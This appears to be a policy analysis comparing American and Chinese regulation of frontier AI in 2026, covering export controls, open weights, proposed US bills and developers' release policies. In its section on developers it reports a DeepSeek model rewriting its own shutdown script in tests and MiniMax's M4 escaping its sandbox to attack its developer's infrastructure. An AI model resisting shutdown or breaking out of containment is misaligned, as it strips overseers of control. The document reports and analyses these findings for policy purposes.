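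The options for appeal were poor. The export regulations let a company appeal to the under secretary in charge of the bureau, Kessler, but he reports to Lutnick. An appeal does not normally suspend the order. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from the statute ordinarily used to challenge federal agencies, which leaves narrower claims, such as that officials exceeded their legal authority.

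Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, made that claim in a lawsuit filed on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the license requirement a week later, so the case may never produce a ruling on whether hosted access is an export. The department could then use the same theory again without a court having tested it. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, with the law still uncertain, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 launch at the government's request.

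### Suspending a service in China

Article 21 of China's 2023 generative AI measures directs regulators to first apply the penalties in other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. If those laws do not cover the violation, regulators can warn the provider, criticize it publicly and order it to fix the problem by a deadline. If the provider refuses, or the violation is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. For serious violations of certain duties, the Cybersecurity Law also lets regulators close a website or app and revoke business licenses.

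Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to act without waiting for officials to intervene. The provider must stop generating the content, remove it and correct the cause, for example by retraining the model. Under Article 20, the CAC can have other organizations use technical means to block noncompliant foreign services that reach users in China.

These powers are better suited to dealing with harmful content, such as insults to revolutionary martyrs, than with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking. The corrections that the CAC announced in September concerned content harmful to minors. No article makes a dangerous capability a violation in itself. If officials learned that a popular chatbot could plan an attack on a power grid, but no user had yet asked it to, they would have to rely on the measures' general language about national security or find some other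 breach. The provider would probably comply anyway, because it needs the same officials' approval for its next model.

Chinese law allows companies to request reconsideration of an administrative penalty or challenge it in court, but a provider has much the same reason not to do so as an American developer that wants federal contracts. The main legal difference is that the Chinese measures explicitly provide for suspension and specify when officials may use it, whereas Lutnick's letter had to rely on treating a chatbot's users as recipients of an export.

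The suspension power does not cover models offered only to customers abroad, so regulators worried about foreign access needed another law.

### The July talks on overseas access

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had spent the previous month discussing such limits with leading AI companies. Nearly all its account comes from people not authorized to speak to the press. The Ministry of Commerce, the economic planning agency and the three companies did not respond to Reuters. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, described the talks as being about export restrictions or licensing, but it relied on the Reuters report, so it is not independent confirmation.

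| Reported in July | Who said so | What followed by October |
|---|---|---|
| The Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to advanced models | Three unnamed people | The ministry proposed export controls and said it had consulted major companies |
| Limits might cover both closed and open models | Two of them | The proposal covers transfers of both kinds, with easier treatment for open ones |
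| Limits might apply only to future models | Two of them | The proposal excludes technology that is already public |
| Leaking or stealing AI technology might become a national security offense | One of them | Not part of the October announcement |
| New rules might restrict who can fund AI start-ups | The same person | Not part of the October announcement |

In April the planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. In June the government tightened its rules on overseas deals involving Chinese technology and data. These public steps make the July report more believable, but they concerned who owns Chinese AI companies, while the unnamed sources described new controls on who could use the models.

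The October proposal mostly stops short of that. On 16 October, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a joint announcement by China's Ministry of Commerce and science ministry, proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalog of prohibited and restricted exports. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a license to export restricted ones. The government updates the catalog regularly. In July 2025, for example, it added battery manufacturing technologies, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025).

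The AI part of the catalog was still a proposal when public comments closed on 15 November. But a registration duty took effect immediately and applies until the revised catalog comes into force. A company must register with the ministry before it sells a listed technology to a foreign buyer, licenses it for use abroad or lets a foreign owner take control of it. The company must name the recipient, the country, the purpose and the expected price.

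On 22 October a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights." *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) notes that neither company had confirmed this. The announcement requires companies only to register, but the post describes registration as if it conferred a right. As with the CAC's filing, a requirement to inform the government may be turning into a requirement to get its permission.

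Foreigners could use DeepSeek without this approval. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that DeepSeek's models were already available abroad, and that the new controls concern the transfer of the technology behind them.

### What the Chinese controls would cover

The CCTV-linked account gives three thresholds for large models: training compute above 10^26 operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability among the top ten in the world. California's SB 53 uses the same compute figure. The parameter threshold would cover many more Chinese models than the compute threshold if officials count all of a model's parameters, not just those active at one time. MiniMax's M4, for example, is probably well below the compute figure but has 2.74 trillion parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to AKE's *China* (2026). The capability threshold would move as models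 improved, and the account does not explain who would rank the models.

The draft would also ban exports of large models trained on "core data," China's most sensitive legal category of data, and restrict exports of models of any size trained on "important data," the next category down. It would ban exports of agents built mainly for defense, critical infrastructure or core government work.

Two entries in the draft address hacking. One would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and the other would restrict exports of technology that uses AI to help find software flaws. A ministry spokesperson said the malicious-code technology could be used against critical infrastructure, the defense industry and government systems, and that controlling it would help keep AI under human control. It is unclear how these entries would apply to general-purpose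 models such as Kimi K3 and its successors, which can write attack code but also do accounting and translate text. If the ability to write attack code were enough, the draft would ban the export of some of China's most popular models.

The draft allows foreigners to use a restricted model through an API, a website, an app or other online software, but a company needs permission to install the model on servers abroad. The ministry promises automatic licenses where the risk is fairly controllable, such as when the company uses its own servers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says this could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while giving Beijing more oversight of sensitive transfers.

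| | US order of June 2026 | Chinese draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreigner uses the model online | License required | No license |
| Foreigner obtains the weights of a new model | License required | License required if the model is restricted; automatic for open release |
| Scope | Two named models from one company | Listed technologies from any Chinese exporter |
| Notice | Letter with immediate effect | Public comment on the list; registration required immediately |

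The Chinese approach protects technology well but does much less to prevent misuse. A foreign criminal who wants help with an attack does not need the model's weights if the online version provides that help. The provider can monitor and block that person, but the export rule does not require it to.

Some of the official reasoning is also about competition. The same announcement covers solar panels and gene therapy. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) quotes Cui Fan, a professor in Beijing, as saying that regular updates help prevent certain cutting-edge technologies from being "cherry-picked." The hacking entries are clearly a response to frontier risk, but not all of the catalog is.

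### Open weights

If a laboratory publishes a model's weights and officials later discover that the model can hack into power companies, they can order the laboratory to delete the files and close its own chatbot, and tell domestic cloud companies not to run the model. Anyone abroad who has already downloaded the weights will still have a copy and can remove the model's safeguards.

Neither country's rules do much to restrict a model once its developer has released it openly. American export regulations generally exclude published software, and China's draft rules similarly exclude technology that has entered the public domain through open release or academic papers. China's filing procedure doesn't affect someone using the model in Brazil, for example.

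Governments have more options before a model is released. An American order could probably stop a company from giving unpublished weights to foreigners, because weights are much closer to ordinary technology than a chatbot's answers. In China, a developer whose model is on the new list may now have to register before publishing its weights. The draft would then give open releases an automatic license, which the ministry says would let companies export almost as soon as they report. This process would give officials advance notice and perhaps a chance to intervene, but as designed it is not a safety review.

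Governments can also control the hardware. The most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of equipment to run at full capacity, so most people who want to use one will run it through a cloud company, which a government can regulate. These limits stop many amateurs, but a well-funded criminal group or a foreign intelligence service could still run a copy in private.

Webster (2026), a specialist in Chinese technology policy, argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness and control. In a July speech, Xi called for encouraging "open source and openness," which some observers took as a commitment to open weights. Webster points out that the speech's second theme was security and controllability. The open-source phrase also appears in a 2017 plan written before large language models existed, when it referred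 more broadly to shared software and research. Chinese leaders have long insisted on pursuing development and security together, even when the two conflict.

One argument for releasing models openly is that it builds influence. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, counts more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen and argues that wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. Companies that build on Qwen may also buy Alibaba's cloud services, and Webster adds that they may come to view China more favorably. For a start-up like DeepSeek, an open release also attracts investors and staff.

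American chip controls strengthen China's case for open weights. A laboratory that is short of chips struggles to serve millions of users while training its next model, but if it publishes the weights, other companies can run the model on their own hardware. The Jamestown Foundation describes support for open weights as a hedge against American restrictions on computing. China has also benefited from other countries' openness. Many of its laboratories built their early models on Meta's Llama, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

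The case for restriction has grown stronger as the models have improved. Mark Witzke, a researcher on US-China technology policy, told Shen (2026) in July that Beijing might make "the same calculation as the US" and decide that the best models are too dangerous to release, especially in open form. At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts proposed requiring a filing for basic open-source tools and a security review for more advanced ones. The most sensitive frontier models would be barred from public release or limited to domestic use. An official journal of China's Supreme People's Court published a summary, which gives the proposal some standing but does not make it government policy.

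Webster doubts that fear of dissent will lead Beijing to restrict open models. A dissident could in theory run one without the CAC's filters, but would need platforms that check identities and monitor posts to reach many people in China. Developers also train some political limits into the weights. Webster considers a cyber threat to China a more plausible reason for restrictions. He concludes that officials saw no unacceptable risk in DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, because they allowed the models' release.

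That is a fair inference about what officials had decided by August, but it is little evidence of how carefully they had looked. Webster could also cite the American and British finding that leading Chinese models were well behind at hacking. In December, however, UK AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in its tests, so the earlier finding no longer holds for the best open model.

The October draft suggests that Beijing was still leaning toward openness. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 became available for download around the time the ministries published the draft, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). But the Ministry of Commerce now has a list of controlled technologies that it can add to and a registration system that companies must use. To block a future open model, it could remove the automatic license or move the model's technology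 from the restricted list to the prohibited one, provided it did so before the developer published the weights.

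## Stricter rules under consideration in both countries

Neither country makes developers submit new models to the government for tests of dangerous capabilities. American legislators have proposed laws requiring this, and the strictest would also halt work on more advanced models. In November 2026, Chinese officials announced plans for safety standards covering AI from development to deployment, but did not publish a text or give a start date. The two governments also discussed AI risk with each other that year, apparently without agreeing to test models together or warn each other of incidents.

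### Compulsory federal testing

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require the Energy Department to set up a testing program within 90 days of enactment. The program would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's SB 53. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over the model's code, training data and weights. A company would be covered once it takes steps to start the training run, so these duties could begin before training does.

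Testers would have to attack a model's safeguards at least as hard as real attackers are likely to. They would estimate how likely the model is to escape control, deceive its operators, threaten critical infrastructure or become a weapon for a foreign adversary. The bill also lists "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets, which would be very hard to measure in a laboratory.

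Its definition of loss of control is far broader than anything in SB 53. It covers a model that "behaves contrary to its instruction," so a chatbot that replied in English after its operator told it to use French would technically count. Testers would have to decide for themselves which failures matter.

Under the bill, a developer that cooperated fully with testing could release its model even if the testers found that the model could shut down a power grid. The department would give the developer a report and recommend precautions, but could not forbid the release. Only a company that refused to take part would be barred from deploying its model, and it would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. A 90-day refusal would cost at least $90 million, whereas SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Publishing a model's weights counts as deployment, so the bill would cover the open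 models that the White House left out of its voluntary framework.

Hawley and Blumenthal designed the program to gather evidence for a permanent system. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to recommend such a system to Congress, with licensing requirements and ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing. The secretary would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, potentially including nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

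The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced and had taken no further action by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently prohibit AI systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

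The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a federal charter. Companies would have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

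The compute threshold is a tenth of California's. MiniMax's M4, trained with an estimated 1.9 × 10^25 operations, would exceed it, although an American pause could not stop MiniMax from training in China. Under the condition for ending the pause, a president could also easily prolong it by leaving posts in the new department unfilled, whether from support for the pause or from neglect.

The bill's most far-reaching part would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics," which are traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. They include deceiving humans, modifying its own functions, and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the first trait listed is the capacity to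 "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and that the bill's sponsors say today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. If so, the bill would outlaw models already in use.

The word "possess" also creates a difficulty with open weights. Circumventing restrictions to hack into computers is another listed trait, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 in British hacking tests. An American security company that downloaded the Chinese model to check its own network could therefore possess a prohibited system.

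Both reckless and intentional violations would carry prison terms of up to 20 years. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They say companies could face "the corporate death penalty."

Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games," according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same risks, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for a "more measured approach."

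In November, Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He said it should be a priority for the new Congress and might attract Republicans. The evaluator METR had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research. A skinny bill would need to define recursive self-improvement, a term the September bill uses once without defining. Nearly every laboratory now uses AI to write code, so legislators would have to decide how much help from AI counts as self-improvement.

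Sanders had earlier proposed an indirect limit on training. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, introduced in the US Senate in March 2026, would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passes AI safety legislation. Developers could still train new models in existing data centers.

### A national standard and the fight over state laws

Congress is considering dozens of bills that would regulate the AI industry or help it grow, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. The most developed proposal for a national frontier standard is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. The bill would give developers of the most advanced models duties that depend on their size. These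 include publishing model cards, assessing and managing catastrophic risks, hiring independent auditors and reporting serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Most of these duties resemble ones that California and New York have already enacted. The main addition would be independent audits, which Illinois has also enacted, starting in January 2028. The bill's effect on the largest developers would depend heavily on whether it replaced the state laws or applied alongside them. Its sponsors want uniform national standards so that companies do not face different rules in different states.

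A federal statute can override, or preempt, state laws on the same subject. Obernolte and Trahan had put forward a longer draft in June, the 269-page Great American AI Act, which would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

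If such a three-year freeze had begun in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act might not have taken effect until 2030, and the Illinois audits would have started two years late.

Incident reporting offers the clearest case for federal preemption, because California and New York already set different deadlines and other states could add their own. The case against preemption is that Congress might replace existing state laws with a weaker standard, or block states from acting while federal agencies spend years writing rules. States have also acted faster than Congress. In September, Governor Newsom signed an executive order to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies. A compromise would let a federal standard override only the state duties it replaces.

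Senate leaders were meanwhile negotiating a stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and a person familiar with the talks. The majority leader, John Thune, was leading the talks with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The draft would create a duty of care, requiring companies to design their most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

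This would give the United States the formal power it lacks. A company could contest a decision before a judge, which Anthropic could not do in practice when the Commerce Department restricted Fable and Mythos in June. But in September the senators had not published a text and were still arguing about who would run the safety tests and how much power the government would hold. Klobuchar said any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to test their models.

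### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Thune will no longer decide which bills reach the Senate floor, and Cruz will lose his chairmanship of the Commerce Committee. Every bill that has not passed by then lapses, so the sponsors of all these proposals will have to reintroduce them.

The result probably helps bills that regulate developers and hurts broad preemption, given how House Democrats received the June draft. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an article on the news site Transformer, strong AI legislation had become much more likely. But President Trump would still have to sign it, or two-thirds of each house would have to override his veto. In September Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. The most likely route to a statute may therefore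 be a bargain structured like the Senate draft, in which Democrats accept some preemption in return for mandatory testing or a power to block releases.

### China's planned standards and laws

In early November an official of China's economic planning agency described a program of new AI rules. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of reports by Bloomberg and others, lists planned laws on data, computing power and algorithms, along with regulation of important applications. The government also plans ethical guidance and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. It would review the rules regularly and revise outdated ones. The reports name DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba as companies the rules would probably cover.

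The commitment to cover development may be the most important part, because a standard for that stage could cover models that a laboratory only uses internally or publishes as weights. The 2023 measures leave out both. A law on computing power could limit large training runs, or it could just as easily promote building data centers. Until officials publish a text, it is unclear which they intend, or whether the standards would include tests for hacking or biological weapons.

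China already has one binding rule on development. In April 2026, the industry ministry and nine other institutions finalized measures that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees to review projects before they proceed. Certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) notes that the draft had required committees only "where conditions permit," and that the final version dropped those words. An ethics committee could in principle stop a dangerous project early. But it belongs to the institution whose work it reviews, and it judges the project from a plan, when the model's abilities may still be unknown.

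China can issue departmental measures quickly. The CAC and four other agencies published draft rules on AI companions in December 2025, finalized them in April 2026 and brought them into force that July. They also softened the draft where companies would have struggled to comply, such as by replacing a requirement that a human take over conversations about suicide with a requirement to take "necessary intervention measures." Any new rules for frontier developers might be softened in similar ways.

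### Scholars' drafts of an AI law

A comprehensive AI law in China is further off. Three groups of legal scholars, at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, China University of Political Science and Law, and Nanjing University, have written drafts. The first two drafts are about 30 pages each. The Nanjing draft, released on 9 April 2026, is only 13 pages because its lead author, Chen Kun, wants a short "basic law" with separate statutes on risk, innovation and the public sector.

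The Nanjing draft has no compute threshold for advanced models. It prohibits certain uses, such as terrorism, large-scale unlawful surveillance and the manipulation of minors. It treats other activities as high-risk if they affect people's lives, safety or basic rights, or take place in settings such as courts, hospitals and critical infrastructure. The category closest to frontier models covers systems that may cause systemic risk because they can make automated decisions, generate synthetic media, mobilize the public, or spread widely or across borders. A very capable agent could qualify because it makes automated decisions, and an open-weight model because it can spread across borders. The listed capabilities include social mobilization, a concern of the CAC since 2018, but not hacking or weapons design.

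None of these drafts has official status. Two articles in state media argued in April that conditions were "not ripe" for a unified law and that such a law would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. Chen's design partly addresses this objection by leaving the details to lower-level rules that ministries can amend, but it would also leave the hardest questions about frontier models to the ministries.

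### Agent guidelines and standards

The guidelines on AI agents that the CAC and other agencies issued in May 2026 are advisory. They are most likely to gain practical force through technical standards, as happened with the content tests for chatbots. TC260 had prepared for this with a 90-page report on agents, which Concordia AI describes. The report identifies 11 threats and matching precautions, mostly for near-term problems such as leaked data, unauthorized use of tools and one failure setting off others. It also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

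TC260 proposed eight new standards and gave six of them priority over the next one to two years. A basic security framework comes first, and others would cover how to test agents, classify agent applications by security level, and manage agents that work together. The testing standard could matter a great deal for frontier risk, because testers would have to watch what an agent does with real tools, whereas under the current chatbot standard they only score answers. It too would have little force unless it were tied to a procedure that companies cannot avoid, such as filing.

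### What the proposals would add

| Proposal | Trigger | License or power to block | Capability tests | Limit on training | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | More than 10^26 operations | No, but developers must take part before release | Yes, by the Energy Department | No | In committee since September 2025 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10^25 operations for the pause; superintelligence or listed traits for the ban | Yes, both a charter and approval | Monitoring by a new department | Yes | Introduced September 2026 |
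| FRONTIER Act | Most advanced models; duties vary with developer size | None announced | Independent audits | None announced | Awaiting a committee in late August |
| Senate draft | Most advanced capabilities | Yes, with appeal to a court | Under negotiation | None reported | No published text |
| China's planned standards and laws | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | Plan announced November 2026 |
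| Nanjing draft law | Use and effects | Bans certain uses | Left mainly to later rules | None specific to advanced models | Scholars' proposal |

The American proposals would change current law more than the Chinese ones. A power to block models would replace a system in which U.S. officials ask for a delay or look for an export they can restrict. Chinese officials can already refuse to approve public chatbots, so a new licensing step would add less there than a test for dangerous capabilities or a duty that applied before public launch.

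### Objections and replies

Cost is a weaker objection to the 10^26 threshold than to the 10^25 threshold. A company that can spend roughly $140 million on a training run can probably afford an audit. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which many start-ups and some research consortia can afford. A start-up would also have to pay its staff while it waited for a charter.

This raises the worry that large firms will capture the system, since they have the lawyers to obtain a charter, the contacts to influence the tests, and an interest in keeping out competitors. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors try to avoid this by scaling duties to a developer's size. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) notes that their June draft also left out most companies that only deploy AI. But exempting small developers leaves a gap, because distillation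 and cheaper training can let them build models with dangerous abilities. Any threshold based on size seems to have this problem, but legislators could reduce it by exempting small companies from paperwork while still testing any model that shows a dangerous ability.

Hawley and Blumenthal's testing program would be classified, so the public might learn little about why testers considered a model dangerous. They could reply that nobody should publish instructions for testing a weapon. The bill also calls for independent assessments where feasible and annual updates to Congress, which is more oversight than the unpublished White House framework offers. A hospital still wouldn't learn from either measure whether the model it was about to buy had performed badly in the tests. The department could publish a short result without revealing the test tasks.

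Trump's main objection is the race with China. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he told the United Nations in September, adding that the United States was well ahead. In the spring, estimates that Geopolitechs collected put the best Chinese models roughly seven or eight months behind. On those figures, a one-year pause would erase the American lead if Chinese laboratories kept their pace. December's British result for Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that the lead in hacking may be smaller.

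Sanders answers the objection that the United States is in a race with China by saying that a driver racing toward a cliff should hit the brakes. That is a good reason to negotiate, but it does not show that China would stop. The bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the industry, oppose a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement, but replied that letting companies rely on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry." The race is a much weaker argument against compulsory testing, which need not delay a release by more than a few weeks.

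Some Chinese experts have argued the opposite in unofficial meetings with Americans, saying that if the United States really feared frontier AI, it would regulate its own companies before asking others to accept limits. If the United States passed a federal testing law, American negotiators could cite it in response.

### Talks between the two governments

The first official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, went badly. American officials raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese side criticized American technology restrictions. According to Geopolitechs, some Americans complained privately that the Chinese delegation consisted largely of diplomats and general policy officials and did not seriously discuss frontier risks.

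On 24 April 2026 a US Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda when Trump met Xi in Beijing the following month. The two sides would discuss how to coordinate on AI safety and on threats from non-state groups. The Wall Street Journal then reported that they were considering regular talks, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected to lead the American side. The proposed subjects were models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous military systems, and attacks by non-state groups using powerful open-source tools. China's Foreign Ministry would not confirm this.

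Xi made a state visit to Washington in September. That week Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said the United States "urgently" needed an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards." This suggests the May summit had not produced one. In November the Chinese planning official was still calling in general terms for international cooperation on safeguards. No agreement on joint testing or on notifying each other of incidents is publicly known.

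Unlike arms inspectors counting missiles, joint testers would need a model's weights, code and perhaps its training data to examine it thoroughly, and some Chinese experts fear that American testers would use that access to gather intelligence. If each country tested only through an ordinary chat interface, neither could be confident that it had seen the other's most dangerous model. Chinese observers also doubt that one American president's promise would last under the next, and some worry that a two-country deal would undercut China's support for the United Nations as the place to negotiate.

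American experts in the unofficial meetings have suggested starting with shared methods for testing models, assessing biological risks and limiting agents' permissions. Neither side would have to hand over a model to do this, or to promise to report serious incidents to the other. But the governments could report only the incidents they knew about, and neither country requires developers to report every loss of control.

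## What developers do under each system

Between October and December 2026, Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek each announced limits on what their strongest models could do or how they would release them. Chinese law required almost none of these limits. American developers publish much more than Chinese ones about the dangers of their models, but the leading American developers did so before California required it. In both countries, the most costly safety decisions of the year went beyond what any AI law required.

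### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on "systemic risk." The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

DeepSeek runs some models on its own servers and offers them through a website or an API, and it also publishes weights for anyone to download. The policy requires separate approval for each route, so a model cleared for the website is not automatically cleared for download (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026). The filters on DeepSeek's servers do not come with the weights, so for every model it plans to publish, DeepSeek will run tests in all four risk areas without those filters (刘, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 2026).

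In a test by Concordia AI about a week earlier, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12 percent of the time with them, ChinaTechNews reports. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model without those guardrails.

DeepSeek tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether the safeguards work, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). It distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to. The distinction is sensible for a hosted service, but a good result on inclination is less reassuring for an open model, because anyone with the weights can retrain it to behave differently.

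DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers for each risk area:

| Tier | Capability in that area | What DeepSeek needs before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | A pass in the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Further analysis against the risk red lines, safeguards, and approval by the ethics committee |
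| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Committee approval and a written internal record of a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability. The red lines refer to categories in a framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory. That framework has no legal force, so the fact that a leading developer's internal rules cite it is some evidence that voluntary research can affect what companies do.

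The tiers have a weak point, which is that they depend on what other companies have released. Suppose DeepSeek trains a model that is slightly worse at hacking than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download and which British testers found equal to Anthropic's Mythos 5. DeepSeek's model would be L1 for cyberattacks, so its hacking ability would not trigger the need for the committee's approval, even though Anthropic keeps a model of similar ability off general sale. DeepSeek could reply that one more such model adds little to what attackers already have. That is often true, but under this system the least cautious developer of open models sets the starting point for DeepSeek's review. DeepSeek's model might also be cheaper to run than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so more attackers could afford to use it.

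The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and may invite outside experts when necessary. Some members will presumably have worked on the product they are judging. DeepSeek keeps the record of the safety margin for an L3 model inside the company. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek公开AI风险管理政策；MiniMax M4 上线，面向长时间编程和智能体任务* (2026) notes that it is not yet clear how DeepSeek will carry out the policy or when it will disclose results.

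Under California's SB 53, a large developer that had published such a policy would have to follow it. DeepSeek has no comparable duty in China. The industry ministry's April measures do require companies to have an AI ethics committee, which may be why the committee exists, but that requirement does not explain the tiers or the tests.

### MiniMax's M4

MiniMax began selling access to M4 on the same day but held back the weights. During training and evaluation, it had found that the model could break published encryption schemes that had no publicly known break. M4 also found and patched many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source code. It combined flaws to escape its sandbox and attack MiniMax's infrastructure, which the company then strengthened, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026).

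MiniMax reduced some of these abilities in the version it sells to the public. It will offer them separately to a limited group of approved research institutions in China. MiniMax has promised to publish the weights once its own staff and outside evaluators have checked the model's safety. It hopes this will take only weeks but has not given a date.

This is close to what Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos. MiniMax did it without a known government order, and its model probably falls well below the 10^26 threshold in American state law. The Chinese filing procedure has no published test that would have detected these abilities.

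The story calls for caution because the evidence comes from MiniMax, and claiming that a model is almost too powerful to release is also good advertising. Yicai asked in a November headline whether similar statements from OpenAI and Anthropic were a warning or marketing. However, MiniMax does admit that M4 is considerably behind the most advanced foreign models (Antipov, 2026, *Китайская MiniMax создала настолько опасный ИИ, что он атаковал собственных разработчиков*). The delay also has some benefit for MiniMax, since anyone who wants to use M4 has to get it from the company until the weights are out.

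How well the restriction works depends on how MiniMax built it. If the company filters requests on its servers, the protection will disappear when it publishes the weights. If it trained the model to be worse at hacking, the protection will remain in the weights until somebody trains the ability back in. The outside evaluators could usefully try to restore the ability this way.

MiniMax also restricts only some of the capabilities that worry regulators. Congressman Greg Casar wants to ban recursive self-improvement, but MiniMax advertises "RSI," the usual abbreviation for it, as one of the tasks at which M4 is at the frontier of Chinese and open-source models. According to Antipov, early versions of M4 helped prepare training data and optimize the computing infrastructure for later ones.

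### Moonshot's training data

When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, it said it had removed cyberattack material from the training data to make the model less dangerous. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, compared with 33 percent for its predecessor.

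So the model failed twice as often as it would have done, but it kept more than four-fifths of the improvement over its predecessor:

*(81 − 33) / (90.5 − 33) ≈ 0.83*

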